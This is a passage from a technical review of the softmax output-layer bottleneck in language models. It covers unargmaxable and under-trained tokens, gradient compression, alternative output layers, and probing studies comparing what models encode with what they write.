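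The half-billion-parameter version has only four exact duplicates but about 1,400 nearly identical rows. Pappalardo measures such cases by the distance from w(t) to the convex hull of the other vectors. This distance equals the largest lead that t can have over its strongest competitor when h has length 1. Neighboring rows in the cluster are at most about 0.0001 apart, so even a state of length 100 would give one of these tokens a lead of no more than 0.01, making it at most 1 percent more probable than its neighbor.

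Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, produces more unargmaxable tokens because it can round different rows to the same values. Rounding the weights of Llama-3.2-1B to 8 bits left 160 to 284 unargmaxable tokens, depending on the rounding scheme. In one scheme, 235 of the 264 unargmaxable tokens were reserved special tokens that ordinary text never uses. Pappalardo checked 32 million positions of Wikipedia text for three models with 8-bit output layers and found no position where the rounding had made the correct next token unargmaxable.

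One 3-bit rounding scheme gave several GPT-2 digit tokens identical rows in the output layer. In 400 Wikipedia documents, Pappalardo found 52 places where the original model chose the correct digit and the rounded model could not. This is the first reading of "has the answer but cannot say it" in a real model, but it required extreme compression. A related scheme raised GPT-2's perplexity from 51 to about 320,000 even at 4 bits. Many deployed models also keep the output layer at 16 bits, although the popular GGUF format does not.

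### Tokens that training hardly touched

A model may also almost never write a token that it hardly saw in training. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text, so some vocabulary entries rarely or never occur in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens. They are also known as glitch tokens, because putting one in a prompt can produce strange output. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

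At every position in the training text, the loss raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others, so a token that is never correct is only pushed down. Land and Bartolo expect such tokens to end up with similar unembedding vectors because they receive nearly the same updates. They therefore average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point in almost the same direction. In models with separate input and output matrices, they look instead for very short input vectors. They then test the top 2 percent of candidates with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token highly probable, and count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1 percent.

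Every model tested had under-trained tokens, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. The confirmed counts were 67 in GPT-2 XL, 462 in Llama 3 70B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. A mismatch between tokenizer and training data seems to be a major cause. GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's tokenizer on different data, had 200, while GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, had only 10. *MUTANT* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison between two versions of a model whose tokenizers shared 90 percent of their vocabulary. Filling the last 10 percent with multi-word units instead of more word fragments produced far fewer under-trained tokens.

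The prompts in these tests ask the model to repeat the token, so a low probability could come from a badly trained input vector instead of the output layer. *GlitchPatch* (2026) defines glitch tokens only by the model's inability to repeat them, spell them or count their characters. These tasks don't show whether some final hidden state would rank the token first.

The forum post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* conjectured that models can't write these tokens because their vectors lie inside the convex hull. That appears to be wrong for most of them. Land and Bartolo confirmed hundreds of under-trained tokens in Llama 3 70B, while Pappalardo found no unargmaxable ones in Llama-3.1-70B, a later release. GPT-2 shows the same contrast, although *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* reports linear programs for GPT-2 small in which at least one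 token could not rank first. When the program did return a supposed solution, another token still scored very slightly higher. The program required a lead of about 0.0000001, which is near the relative precision of 32-bit numbers, so rounding may account for the disagreement.

Under-training can still produce tokens that can never rank first. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, rare tokens kept short output-layer rows that lie close together, and 8-bit rounding merged more rows into the same cluster. The tokens that rounding newly prevented from ranking first had a median row length of 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the rest. By contrast, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that many of GPT-2's glitch tokens have unusually long rows, which tend to point away from the offset that the final normalization adds to every state. Such a row can lie well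 outside the hull and still give its token a strongly negative logit after almost any prompt.

### A possible winner may never win

Even if a search finds a vector h that ranks a token first, the network may not compute that h from any prompt. Showing that no such h exists is a much stronger result, because it means the token can't rank first for any prompt.

GPT-2's final normalization cannot produce most vectors, because it subtracts the mean, which removes one dimension, and fixes the length of the state before applying the learned factors and offset. The search may therefore find a vector that the normalization could not produce from any input. Models that divide by the root mean square and add no offset or bias avoid this problem, because their normalization can produce a state in every direction and only direction affects the ranking. But the earlier layers still have to produce the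 direction that ranks a token first when that token is the right answer.

Grivas and colleagues suspect that states their search has trouble finding may also be hard to reach in training. The search's difficulty varied a lot even between three Chinese–English models that differed only in their random starting weights. The quick search failed on 8, 3 and 366 tokens, all of which the linear program then showed could rank first. Grivas and colleagues didn't test whether the models produced those tokens less often.

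Pappalardo ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 Wikipedia documents, once at 16 bits and once with a 4-bit method that leaves the output layer at higher precision, so the set of tokens that could rank first should have stayed the same. But the hidden states the model reached did change, which altered 29.4 percent of its greedy choices, and 1,842 tokens that had ranked first at least once at 16 bits never did at 4 bits. Some of those tokens would probably rank first again in a larger sample, since a rare token may do so only once in 500 documents.

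## Training experiments that narrow or replace the output layer

The output layer also affects what the earlier layers learn, because every correction to them during training passes through the unembedding matrix. An unsuitable output layer could therefore keep a model from ever learning that the Empire State Building is in New York. The model would answer wrongly, but a probe wouldn't find the fact either, so this failure wouldn't by itself create a gap between probe results and written answers. If the model had learned the fact and the output layer blocked it, only the written answers would be less accurate. The training experiments measure loss and benchmark scores, which get worse in both cases and so don't distinguish between them.

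### Replacements for softmax

Yang and colleagues proposed the mixture of softmaxes to get around the rank limit. From the network's last vector g, the model computes K hidden states, h(k) = tanh(W(k) g), and K weights π(k) that add up to 1. Each state goes through the same unembedding matrix and a softmax of its own, and the model averages the probabilities:

p(v) = Σ π(k) p(v | h(k))

The log of such an average is not a linear function of the states, so the rank bound no longer holds.

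A mixture of two softmaxes can closely match the friends' coin toss between Paris and Italy, where a single softmax can't give both names more than 0.25. In the two-dimensional example, Paris is at (1, 1) and Italy is at (−1, −1). One component can use h = (2, 2), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.96, and the other can use h = (−2, −2), which gives "Italy" 0.96. With equal weights, the mixture gives "Paris" and "Italy" 0.48 each, and "Rome" and "France" 0.02 each.

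Yang and colleagues tested the mixture in recurrent networks with about as many parameters as the ordinary models. Test perplexity fell on all three text collections.

| Text collection | Ordinary softmax | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 54.44 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.8 | 61.45 |
| One Billion Word | 42.77 | 37.10 |

A control averaged the K states before a single softmax, which uses the same number of parameters but keeps the rank limit. Without a final fine-tuning stage, the control scored 57.55 on Penn Treebank, between the ordinary model's 58.95 and the mixture's 55.97. On WikiText-2 it scored 65.98, slightly worse than the ordinary model. The extra structure therefore accounts for about half the mixture's gain on Penn Treebank and none of it on WikiText-2.

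Rank may explain part of the remaining improvement. Going from 3 components to 15 raised the rank of the log-probabilities on Penn Treebank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered perplexity from 58.62 to 55.97, which Yang and colleagues take as strong support for their theory. But the control had a rank of only 280 and still beat the three-component mixture, so rank can't be the whole explanation. Better support comes from the mixture's failure to improve models that predict single characters, whose vocabulary is so small that the rank limit doesn't apply.

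The mixture made training two to three times slower in most settings with up to 15 components. The experiments used a width D of a few hundred, and the benefit may be smaller at the larger widths of current models.

Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018), in *Sigsoftmax*, raise the rank without adding parameters. They multiply each exponential by a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), before normalizing:

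p(v) = exp z(v) σ(z(v)) / Σ exp z(u) σ(z(u))

For large positive logits, the sigmoid is close to 1 and changes little. For very negative ones, it is close to exp z, so the token's score falls twice as fast. Sigsoftmax probabilities can therefore change when all logits shift by the same amount, while softmax probabilities stay the same. If the four logits in the invented city model all dropped by 5, softmax would still give "Chicago" 0.44 and "New" 0.36, but sigsoftmax would give them 0.52 and 0.38. Kanai and colleagues report that sigsoftmax outperforms softmax in language modeling, and that a mixture of sigsoftmaxes outperforms a mixture of softmaxes.

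Sigsoftmax and the learned increasing functions proposed in 2019 preserve the order of the logits, so if a model trained with one of them gives better greedy answers, the improvement must come from what the model learned.

### How the training signal passes through the output layer

In *Why Do Small Language Models Underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) suspected that the output layer disturbs training. According to Godey and Artzi's summary of that work, unembedding vectors can crowd into a narrow cone during training, and in small models this can coincide with a drop in performance. The 2024 paper links the crowding to the softmax bottleneck and hypothesizes that training becomes unstable once the output layer has, in a sense, used up its dimensions. Godey and Artzi give a more specific mechanism in *Lost in Backpropagation*.

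Take one position in the training text, where t is the correct next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is a list of V numbers: p(v) for each wrong token and p(t) − 1 for the right one. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output backwards, multiplies this list by Wᵀ. The gradient for the final hidden state is then

Σ p(v) w(v) − w(t)

This has only D numbers, and the prediction error at this position reaches the earlier layers through them alone.

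The city model shows the distortion. Suppose the training text continues with "New" while the state is h = (2, 1, 1). The table compares a step that changes the logits directly with one that changes only h. Both use a step size of 1, much larger than in real training, and the example omits the final normalization.

| Token | Direct change to logit | Change to logit through h |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | −0.44 | −0.06 |
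| New | +0.64 | +0.17 |
| NYC | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| Boston | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The step through h raises "NYC" more than "New", although "NYC" is a wrong continuation here. Their unembedding vectors are similar, so moving h towards one also raises the other. A small step still makes "New" more probable, so the model learns from it, but less directly.

Godey and Artzi found similar side effects in GPT-2 with the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When "Wayne" is the correct token, the signal that gets through also favors "Rooney" and "Bruce". For "May", it favors other months but also "Might" and "Must", and for "1907", it favors nearby years and the fragment "metry".

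They also prove that one step of gradient descent changes the table of logits over all contexts by a matrix of rank at most 2D, with up to D from the change in the hidden states and up to D from the change in W. The gradient for that table has rank close to V under mild conditions, so the step can't follow it exactly. A mixture of softmaxes doesn't remove this obstacle, because the gradient still has to pass back to h, a vector of D numbers, whatever function turns h into logits.

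Since rank is a poor measure of an error's size, Godey and Artzi measured how much of the gradient is lost. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's norm, or length, lies in directions that Wᵀ maps to zero.

When the lost part has 95 to 99 percent of the length, the surviving part has 31 to 14 percent, not 5 to 1 percent, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to the square of the whole. A random D-dimensional subspace would keep D/V of the squared length on average. With D = 4,096 and V = 49,152, that is one twelfth, so 29 percent of the length survives and 96 percent is lost. The measured losses are therefore about what the shape of the matrix alone would produce.

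An unembedding matrix better aligned with the gradient could keep more of it. For Pythia-1B, which has D = 2,048, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions capture 70 percent of the gradient, but training doesn't seem to align the matrix with those directions. Keeping more of the gradient's length would help only if the lost part contained something the earlier layers could use.

### Eight models with different output layers

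Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters to see how the rank of the output layer, or head, affects training. The models share the same six-layer transformer design, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and differ only in the output layer. That layer first maps the final hidden state to r numbers, then computes 49,152 logits from them. The head rank r doubles from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Each model trained on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

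Validation loss improved with every increase in rank. The model of rank 4,096 reached the final loss of the model of rank 32 after only 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster. The table gives final results for five of the eight models. The average covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, and LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Head rank | Average benchmark score (%) | LAMBADA perplexity |
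|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 406.6 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 73.2 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 37.3 |

Most of the improvement comes at ranks far below those of current models. Raising the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 added only 0.3 points to the average, and after 5 billion tokens the model of rank 2,048 was slightly ahead. There was only one model at each rank, so a difference this small could be chance. The 16-fold speedup therefore doesn't mean that ordinary models would train 16 times faster with a better output layer.

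A layer of rank 32 ignores 4,064 of the final hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, so it is a bottleneck, unlike an ordinary output layer, which preserves the state. It limits both what the model can express and the training signal that passes back through the layer, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from each.

### Narrowing only the signal that returns

Murugan (August 2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separates the two effects experimentally. The model computes its logits with the full unembedding matrix, which is updated as usual, and only the gradient sent back to the earlier layers changes. Murugan passes that gradient through the best lower-rank approximation of the matrix, then rescales it to its usual size so that the effect of a smaller gradient isn't mistaken for the effect of lower rank.

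The comparison models have a narrow output layer like Godey and Artzi's, which restricts both directions. Murugan used a small byte-level model with D = 32 and a larger model with D = 96 and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The table shows how much each restriction raised validation loss, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | Rank kept | Returning signal only | Narrow output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
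| Bytes | 16 of 32 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Bytes | 8 of 32 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Bytes | 4 of 32 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| Tokens | 48 of 96 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

In the larger model, halving the rank of the returning signal raised the loss by 0.0586 (95 percent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.101), while halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.1795 (0.155 to 0.204). Most of the harm at half rank therefore seems to come from changing the forward computation. The smaller effect is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero when the seed Murugan used to choose learning rates is excluded.

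However, restricting the returning signal alone reproduces more of the harm when the restriction is more severe. It reproduces about a third of the harm in the larger model, and in the byte model 44 percent at rank 16 and 69 percent at rank 4. Godey and Artzi's most extreme comparison, rank 32 against 4,096, involves an even more severe restriction. The returning signal could therefore have contributed substantially to the harm they found, though these shares come from a tiny model and the two kinds of harm need not add up.

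Murugan also objects to calling the rest of the gradient lost. The update to the unembedding matrix uses the full list of V numbers:

gradient for W = (gradient for the logits) hᵀ

In the city example, this update changes the four logits in the same proportions as the direct step. It moves the vectors of "New" and "NYC" apart, which the step through h couldn't do. The same update changes the logits in every other context whose state isn't perpendicular to h, so the output layer can't correct each context independently. When Murugan removed from this update the part of the gradient that doesn't reach h, the byte model's loss rose by 0.625, more than under any restriction in the table. That result comes from three seeds.

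These results don't show whether the earlier layers would learn more if the missing part of the gradient reached them too. Murugan tried several extra ways to send it there, including fixed random matrices and additional prediction losses at middle layers, but none reliably beat ordinary backpropagation with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi's attempts, such as pushing W towards orthogonality or penalizing misaligned updates, slowed training.

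Murugan's paper is a single-author preprint developed with OpenAI's Codex, and its larger model has 2.26 million parameters. Godey and Artzi's models are nearly 900 times as large and were trained on about 9,000 times as many tokens. Murugan's design is better suited to finding the cause, but its effect sizes may not carry over to larger models.

### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi also ran an experiment in which the limits on expression shouldn't matter. They invented a language in which each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A network with D of at least 2 can in principle predict this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary, by the same result that lets any token rank first. They trained transformers with 106 million parameters outside the embeddings and D = 576 on 41 million tokens of this language, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols.

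The models learned to repeat a symbol when the vocabulary was small, but had more trouble as it grew. In sample texts, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol correctly, but the one with 32,768 soon drifted to others. At the largest vocabulary, none of the learning rates Godey and Artzi tried led to proper convergence. Since each symbol still appeared about 300 times in training, they attribute the failure to the compressed gradient.

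Those 300 appearances are not independent, because each text has 64 positions. Murugan points out that the largest vocabulary leaves only about 4.9 separate texts per symbol. The same calculation gives 39 at 16,384 symbols. A larger vocabulary compresses the gradient more, but it also gives each symbol less varied data.

Murugan tested the effect of repetition with a much simpler network, which had to learn a fixed random pairing of symbols. With 128 training positions per symbol, the network reached 100 percent accuracy when the positions came from 128 separate texts and 26.6 percent when they came from two texts of 64 positions each. This doesn't quite reproduce the original task, because a transformer could learn a general rule for copying and a random pairing has no such rule. But a transformer that copies still needs a usable unembedding vector for every symbol, and it has few chances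 to learn one.

Murugan also enlarged the byte model's output from 256 to 4,096 tokens, without changing the data, by adding tokens that are never correct. The loss stayed at about 2.26. This is evidence against the idea that a high ratio of V to D does harm by itself. But a model can learn early in training to give such tokens almost no probability, and they then add little to the gradient. Tokens that are sometimes correct could behave differently.

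### An output layer that can also copy

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, an October 2026 paper, add a second route to the text instead of repairing the first. About 60 percent of the tokens in the web text they train on have already appeared in the preceding context of up to 4,096 tokens. Their copy head compares the current hidden state with the hidden state at each earlier position and computes a softmax over positions. Adding up the probabilities of positions that hold the same token gives a distribution over tokens, and the model mixes it with the ordinary one:

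p(v) = (1 − λ) p_LM(v) + λ p_copy(v)

The network recomputes λ at every step. A token that could never rank first in the ordinary output layer can rank first here if it occurs in the context.

The copy head also gives the gradient another route. It produces one score per earlier position instead of one per vocabulary entry, so early in a text it produces few scores and compresses the gradient little. In a model with 135 million parameters, this route preserves up to 85 percent of the gradient's norm, while the ordinary output layer loses over 99 percent.

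Models with the copy head had lower loss at every size up to 1.7 billion parameters. At that size, the version with full attention reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster and averaged 63.1 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5 percent for the ordinary model. The largest gain was 2.5 points on LAMBADA, where the missing word often appears earlier in the passage. In the repeated-symbol language, an ordinary model reached only 34 percent accuracy at the largest vocabulary, about 512,000 symbols, whereas the model with the copy head solved the task at every vocabulary size. This result fits both the gradient explanation and Murugan's. A model that can point to an earlier position doesn't need to learn a separate unembedding vector for each symbol.

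Godey and Artzi tested the cause more directly in two further experiments. In the first, they kept the copy head but blocked its gradient from reaching the earlier layers, and the improvement in perplexity shrank from 0.49 to 0.12. In the second, they trained models on bytes, where the vocabulary has 257 entries and D is 576, so the output layer compresses nothing. The copy head then gave no improvement. The mixture of softmaxes had likewise given none on characters.

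These results make the gradient explanation more plausible but don't settle it. Blocking the gradient also stops the earlier layers from learning to find the right position to copy from, which would hurt the copy head even if the ordinary output layer compressed nothing. Copying a byte may also save less work than copying a whole word. Stronger evidence is that the models with a copy head predict tokens more accurately even when they give copying almost no weight. Their earlier layers seem to have learned more, but it is still unclear whether this comes from a less compressed gradient or simply from being trained to copy.

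For a question like "Where is the Empire State Building located?", the copy head can't supply "New" unless that token is already in the prompt. It could help only indirectly, through what the rest of the network learned.

### The missing test of factual recall

None of these experiments compares the answers a probe can recover with the answers the model writes, so the most direct test of the output layer's role is missing. That test would involve training otherwise identical models with different output layers, asking them factual questions, and fitting the same kind of probe to each. An output layer that mainly limits learning should make both the probe and the written answers less accurate, while one that blocks facts the model has learned should make only the written answers less accurate.

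Godey and Artzi's eight models could be used to test whether a compressed training signal makes a model write fewer of the answers that a probe can find, but their narrow output layers would complicate the result. A probe on the 4,096 numbers of the final hidden state could read a fact from dimensions that a layer of rank 32 ignores, whereas an ordinary output layer ignores none. Murugan's method avoids this problem because it leaves the forward computation unchanged. Applied to a model large enough to have learned many facts, it could isolate the effect of the training signal.

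## Comparisons of what probes read with what models generate

No one has yet trained models that differ only in their output layers and tested what they recall, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary models. Gekhman and colleagues collected possible answers to each question and compared how well a probe ranked them with how well the model's own probabilities did. Their results show how large the gap is and can be used to test some predictions about the output layer.

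### Measuring knowledge by pairs

Knowledge, in this study, is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sort the plausible answers into correct and incorrect ones and form every pair that has one of each. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer a scores strictly higher than the incorrect answer b:

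K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

A random ranking has a K of about 0.5. A fact counts as fully known only if K is exactly 1, so a model must rank both "NYC" and "New York City" above every wrong city. K doesn't depend on which answer the decoding rule selects. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it just by recognizing which questions are easy.

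A model has hidden knowledge, on this definition, if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score. Internal scores may use hidden states, while external scores may use only token probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores: the probability of the answer, P(a | q), its length-normalized version, and P(True). For P(True), they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and asked it to reply "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it was incorrect. P(True) is the probability of "A" when softmax covers only those two letters.

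The internal score comes from the linear probe, trained on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the training data included that correct answer and one incorrect answer, sampled at a temperature of 2 to make mistakes more likely. The researchers trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on a separate development set.

Taken literally, the definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score. No probe on the final hidden state could do that, because an external score could recover the state almost completely from the exact probabilities and then apply the probe's weights. The study instead tests whether a probe beats three natural ways of using the probabilities.

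### How large the gap is

Gekhman and colleagues gave about 1,700 test questions to each of three small open-weight models from 2024: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The questions were about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous.

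For every question, the researchers took the greedy answer, sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1, and added the dataset's own answer (the gold answer) if it was missing. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged which answers were correct. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the judge had missed no correct answers, and at least 90 percent of the answers it accepted were right for each of the four relations.

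The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. Its average lead over the best external score was 40 percent (57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama). These percentages are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. In a smaller test on the larger Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5 percent.

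P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the 40 percent gap is between the probe and the model's judgment of whether a proposed answer is correct. The gap between the probe and P(a | q), the probability that the model writes the answer unaided, is larger.

One question put to Gemma, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", shows how the scores can disagree. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones.

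| Answer | Correct | Generation probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
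| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction in which the correct answer scores higher. By generation probability, "Volvo" scores higher than every incorrect answer except "BMW", but "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three incorrect answers and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so its K is 1.

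K can be 1 even when the probe's scores indicate considerable uncertainty. Its highest score is 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", which means that even this answer is rated slightly more likely to be wrong than right. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

In 1,000 samples, the model wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The longer name has a length-normalized score of about 0.001, so if it has three tokens, including the end marker, its probability is about 0.001 cubed, or one in a billion. The complete answer "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012, so its first token must be at least that likely. If both answers start with the same token, the probability of continuing with "Buses" and then stopping is well under one in a million. The low probability of "Volvo Buses" would then come mostly from the tokens after the first. The first token matters more for the choice of company, since "BMW"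 is over 60 times as probable as "Volvo" as a complete answer.

### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 64 percent of questions, the 1,000 samples did not include the gold answer, and for 56 percent they included no correct answer in any wording. The Volvo question counts only toward the 64 percent, because "Volvo" is also correct.

Gekhman and colleagues report that the probe ranked a gold answer the model had never sampled above every wrong candidate in 9 percent of all questions. They also give a stricter figure of 7.2 percent, which counts only questions with no correct sample at all, a gold answer with a generation probability below 0.01, and a K of 1. The probability limit can't explain much of the difference, since an answer with a probability of 0.01 would almost certainly appear in 1,000 draws. Some of the difference may come from questions like the Volvo one, where the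 model sampled another correct wording.

These cases, 9 percent of questions, make up about one sixth of the 56 percent with no correct sample. On the rest, the probe also scored at least one wrong answer above a correct one. The model may lack those facts, or a single linear probe may not be good enough to find them. Because of the second possibility, Gekhman and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

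They also used each score to choose a final answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
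| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Choosing the most probable sample improved accuracy over greedy decoding by only 1.1 points on average, while choosing with the probe improved it by 2.5 points. The probe's accuracy was still far below the 44.3 percent that a perfect judge would reach. It selected a correct answer for only a little over half of the questions where the samples contained one.

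Adding the missing gold answers to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0 percent. No practical system could do this, because it would need to know the answers already, but the result is useful as a measurement. With a correct candidate always available, the probe scored 10.8 points higher than greedy decoding, a gain equal to about one seventh of the questions greedy decoding got wrong. Readers could easily infer from the 40 percent relative gap in K that models hold back a much larger share of answers.

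The two measures also rank the models differently. Gemma has the largest gap in K, but when the gold answers are added it gains only 4.9 points over greedy decoding, compared with 12.4 for Llama and 15.1 for Mistral. K counts every correctly ordered pair, while choosing the right answer requires a correct candidate to score higher than all the wrong ones. The gap in K is also measured against P(True), while the gains in the table are measured against greedy decoding.

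### Does the probe read knowledge or plausibility?

A probe could be accurate without reading anything about the fact in question. It might learn what right answers tend to look like, such as complete names of well-known people, and give higher scores to candidates of that kind.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this in several ways. The training and test questions share no subjects or objects, so the probe can't have memorized the test facts, and a further check found that the training facts didn't help to classify the test answers. The wrong candidates come from the model's own samples, so many of them are plausible. If the probe only preferred the answers the model was most likely to write, P(a | q) would rank the answers equally well, but it doesn't. The researchers also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, because on other questions the hidden states might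 contain no information about correctness, and the probe might learn mainly plausibility.

These answer the simplest forms of the objection well, but the training data allow another. Every correct training answer was a greedy answer that matched the gold wording, whereas every incorrect one was sampled at a temperature of 2, where odd or garbled names are more common. The probe could have learned to score clean wording higher, and the gold answers added to the test set are also cleanly worded. This can't be the whole explanation, because it would also raise the scores of clean but wrong answers such as "BMW". A more direct test would add the gold answer from a different question of the same type, such as the name of another person's spouse, to the candidate answers and measure how often the probe ranks it first.

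*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. Its experiments corrupted hidden states at each layer to trace how information about the subject of a question reaches the answer. Wrong answers that rest on a strong association with the subject went through nearly the same internal process as correct ones. "BMW" looks like an error of this kind, since the model's training data probably mentions the B58 engine many times. The probe still ranked "BMW" below both correct answers, so probes can sometimes separate such errors from correct answers.

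A probe may also pick up information that isn't specific to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's internal states predict the correctness of its answers better than an outside model can. On questions where models disagreed, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5 percent in factual datasets and none in mathematics. This suggests that the private signal is small and that much of a probe's success comes from things other models can also detect, such as how hard a question is. The result doesn't transfer directly to the work of Gekhman and colleagues, who compare many answers to the same question and so remove the effect of difficulty.

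### The probe and the model start from different states

Even if the probe reads knowledge, it reads a different hidden state from the one the model uses to start its answer. The model starts from h(q), the final hidden state at the end of the question, while the probe reads h(q, a), the state after a candidate answer is added to the question. A high probe score shows that h(q, a) contains evidence about the answer, but the output layer can only lose information that h(q) contains.

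The difference matters because once "Volvo Buses" is in the input, the network can retrieve what it has stored about Volvo Buses, which may include the names of its buses. Given only the question, it has to get from "Volvo B58" to the manufacturer, and the association between B58 and BMW makes that harder.

To take a more extreme case, someone who doesn't know the prime factors of 8,633 can still confirm by multiplying that they are 89 and 97. A probe trained on brain activity recorded after the person multiplied could identify the right factors, but nobody would conclude that the person had known them before multiplying and failed to say them.

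P(True) has the same advantage as the probe, because its prompt also contains the candidate answer. P(True) and P(a | q) are both computed through the output layer, but P(True) ranks answers better in every setting Gekhman and colleagues tested. Part of the gap between the probe and P(a | q) therefore appears even without a probe, as a difference between recognizing an answer and producing it.

A fairer comparison would probe h(q) itself, at the position where the answer begins. Experiments that supply the correct first token and let the model finish also change the state, but much less than supplying a complete candidate answer does.

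### Facts that come out in one context but not another

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gap using only what models write, which allows it to include commercial models whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. It shares three authors with *Inside-Out*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

They distinguish encoding a fact from recalling it. One of their 2,150 facts, all from Wikipedia, is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test encoding, they give the model the article's text up to Paterson's name and ask it to continue. They also give it the same text and ask who the bassist was. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to either task are correct, out of eight samples.

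The recall test consists of four short questions, asked without the article. Two ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask for the band. To pass, a model must answer each question correctly more than half the time. These tests were run on 13 models, once with thinking, in which the model writes intermediate text before answering, and once without.

Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent when answering directly and 11 to 12 percent with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for these models is access to stored facts, since few of the facts are missing altogether.

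Some of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which requires success on only one of two encoding tasks but on all four recall questions. If a model passed each recall question independently with a probability of 0.92, it would pass all four only 72 percent of the time. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the effect should be smaller. The gap remains when scoring includes only the direct questions, which have the same answers as the encoding tasks. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts on those questions. It could write the other 17 percent or so after the article, but not reliably after a short question.

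The article may also help the model work out an answer it hasn't stored. The passages have a median length of 100 words, and each supplies details that a short question leaves out. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the passage, but a list of band members might still narrow the possibilities.

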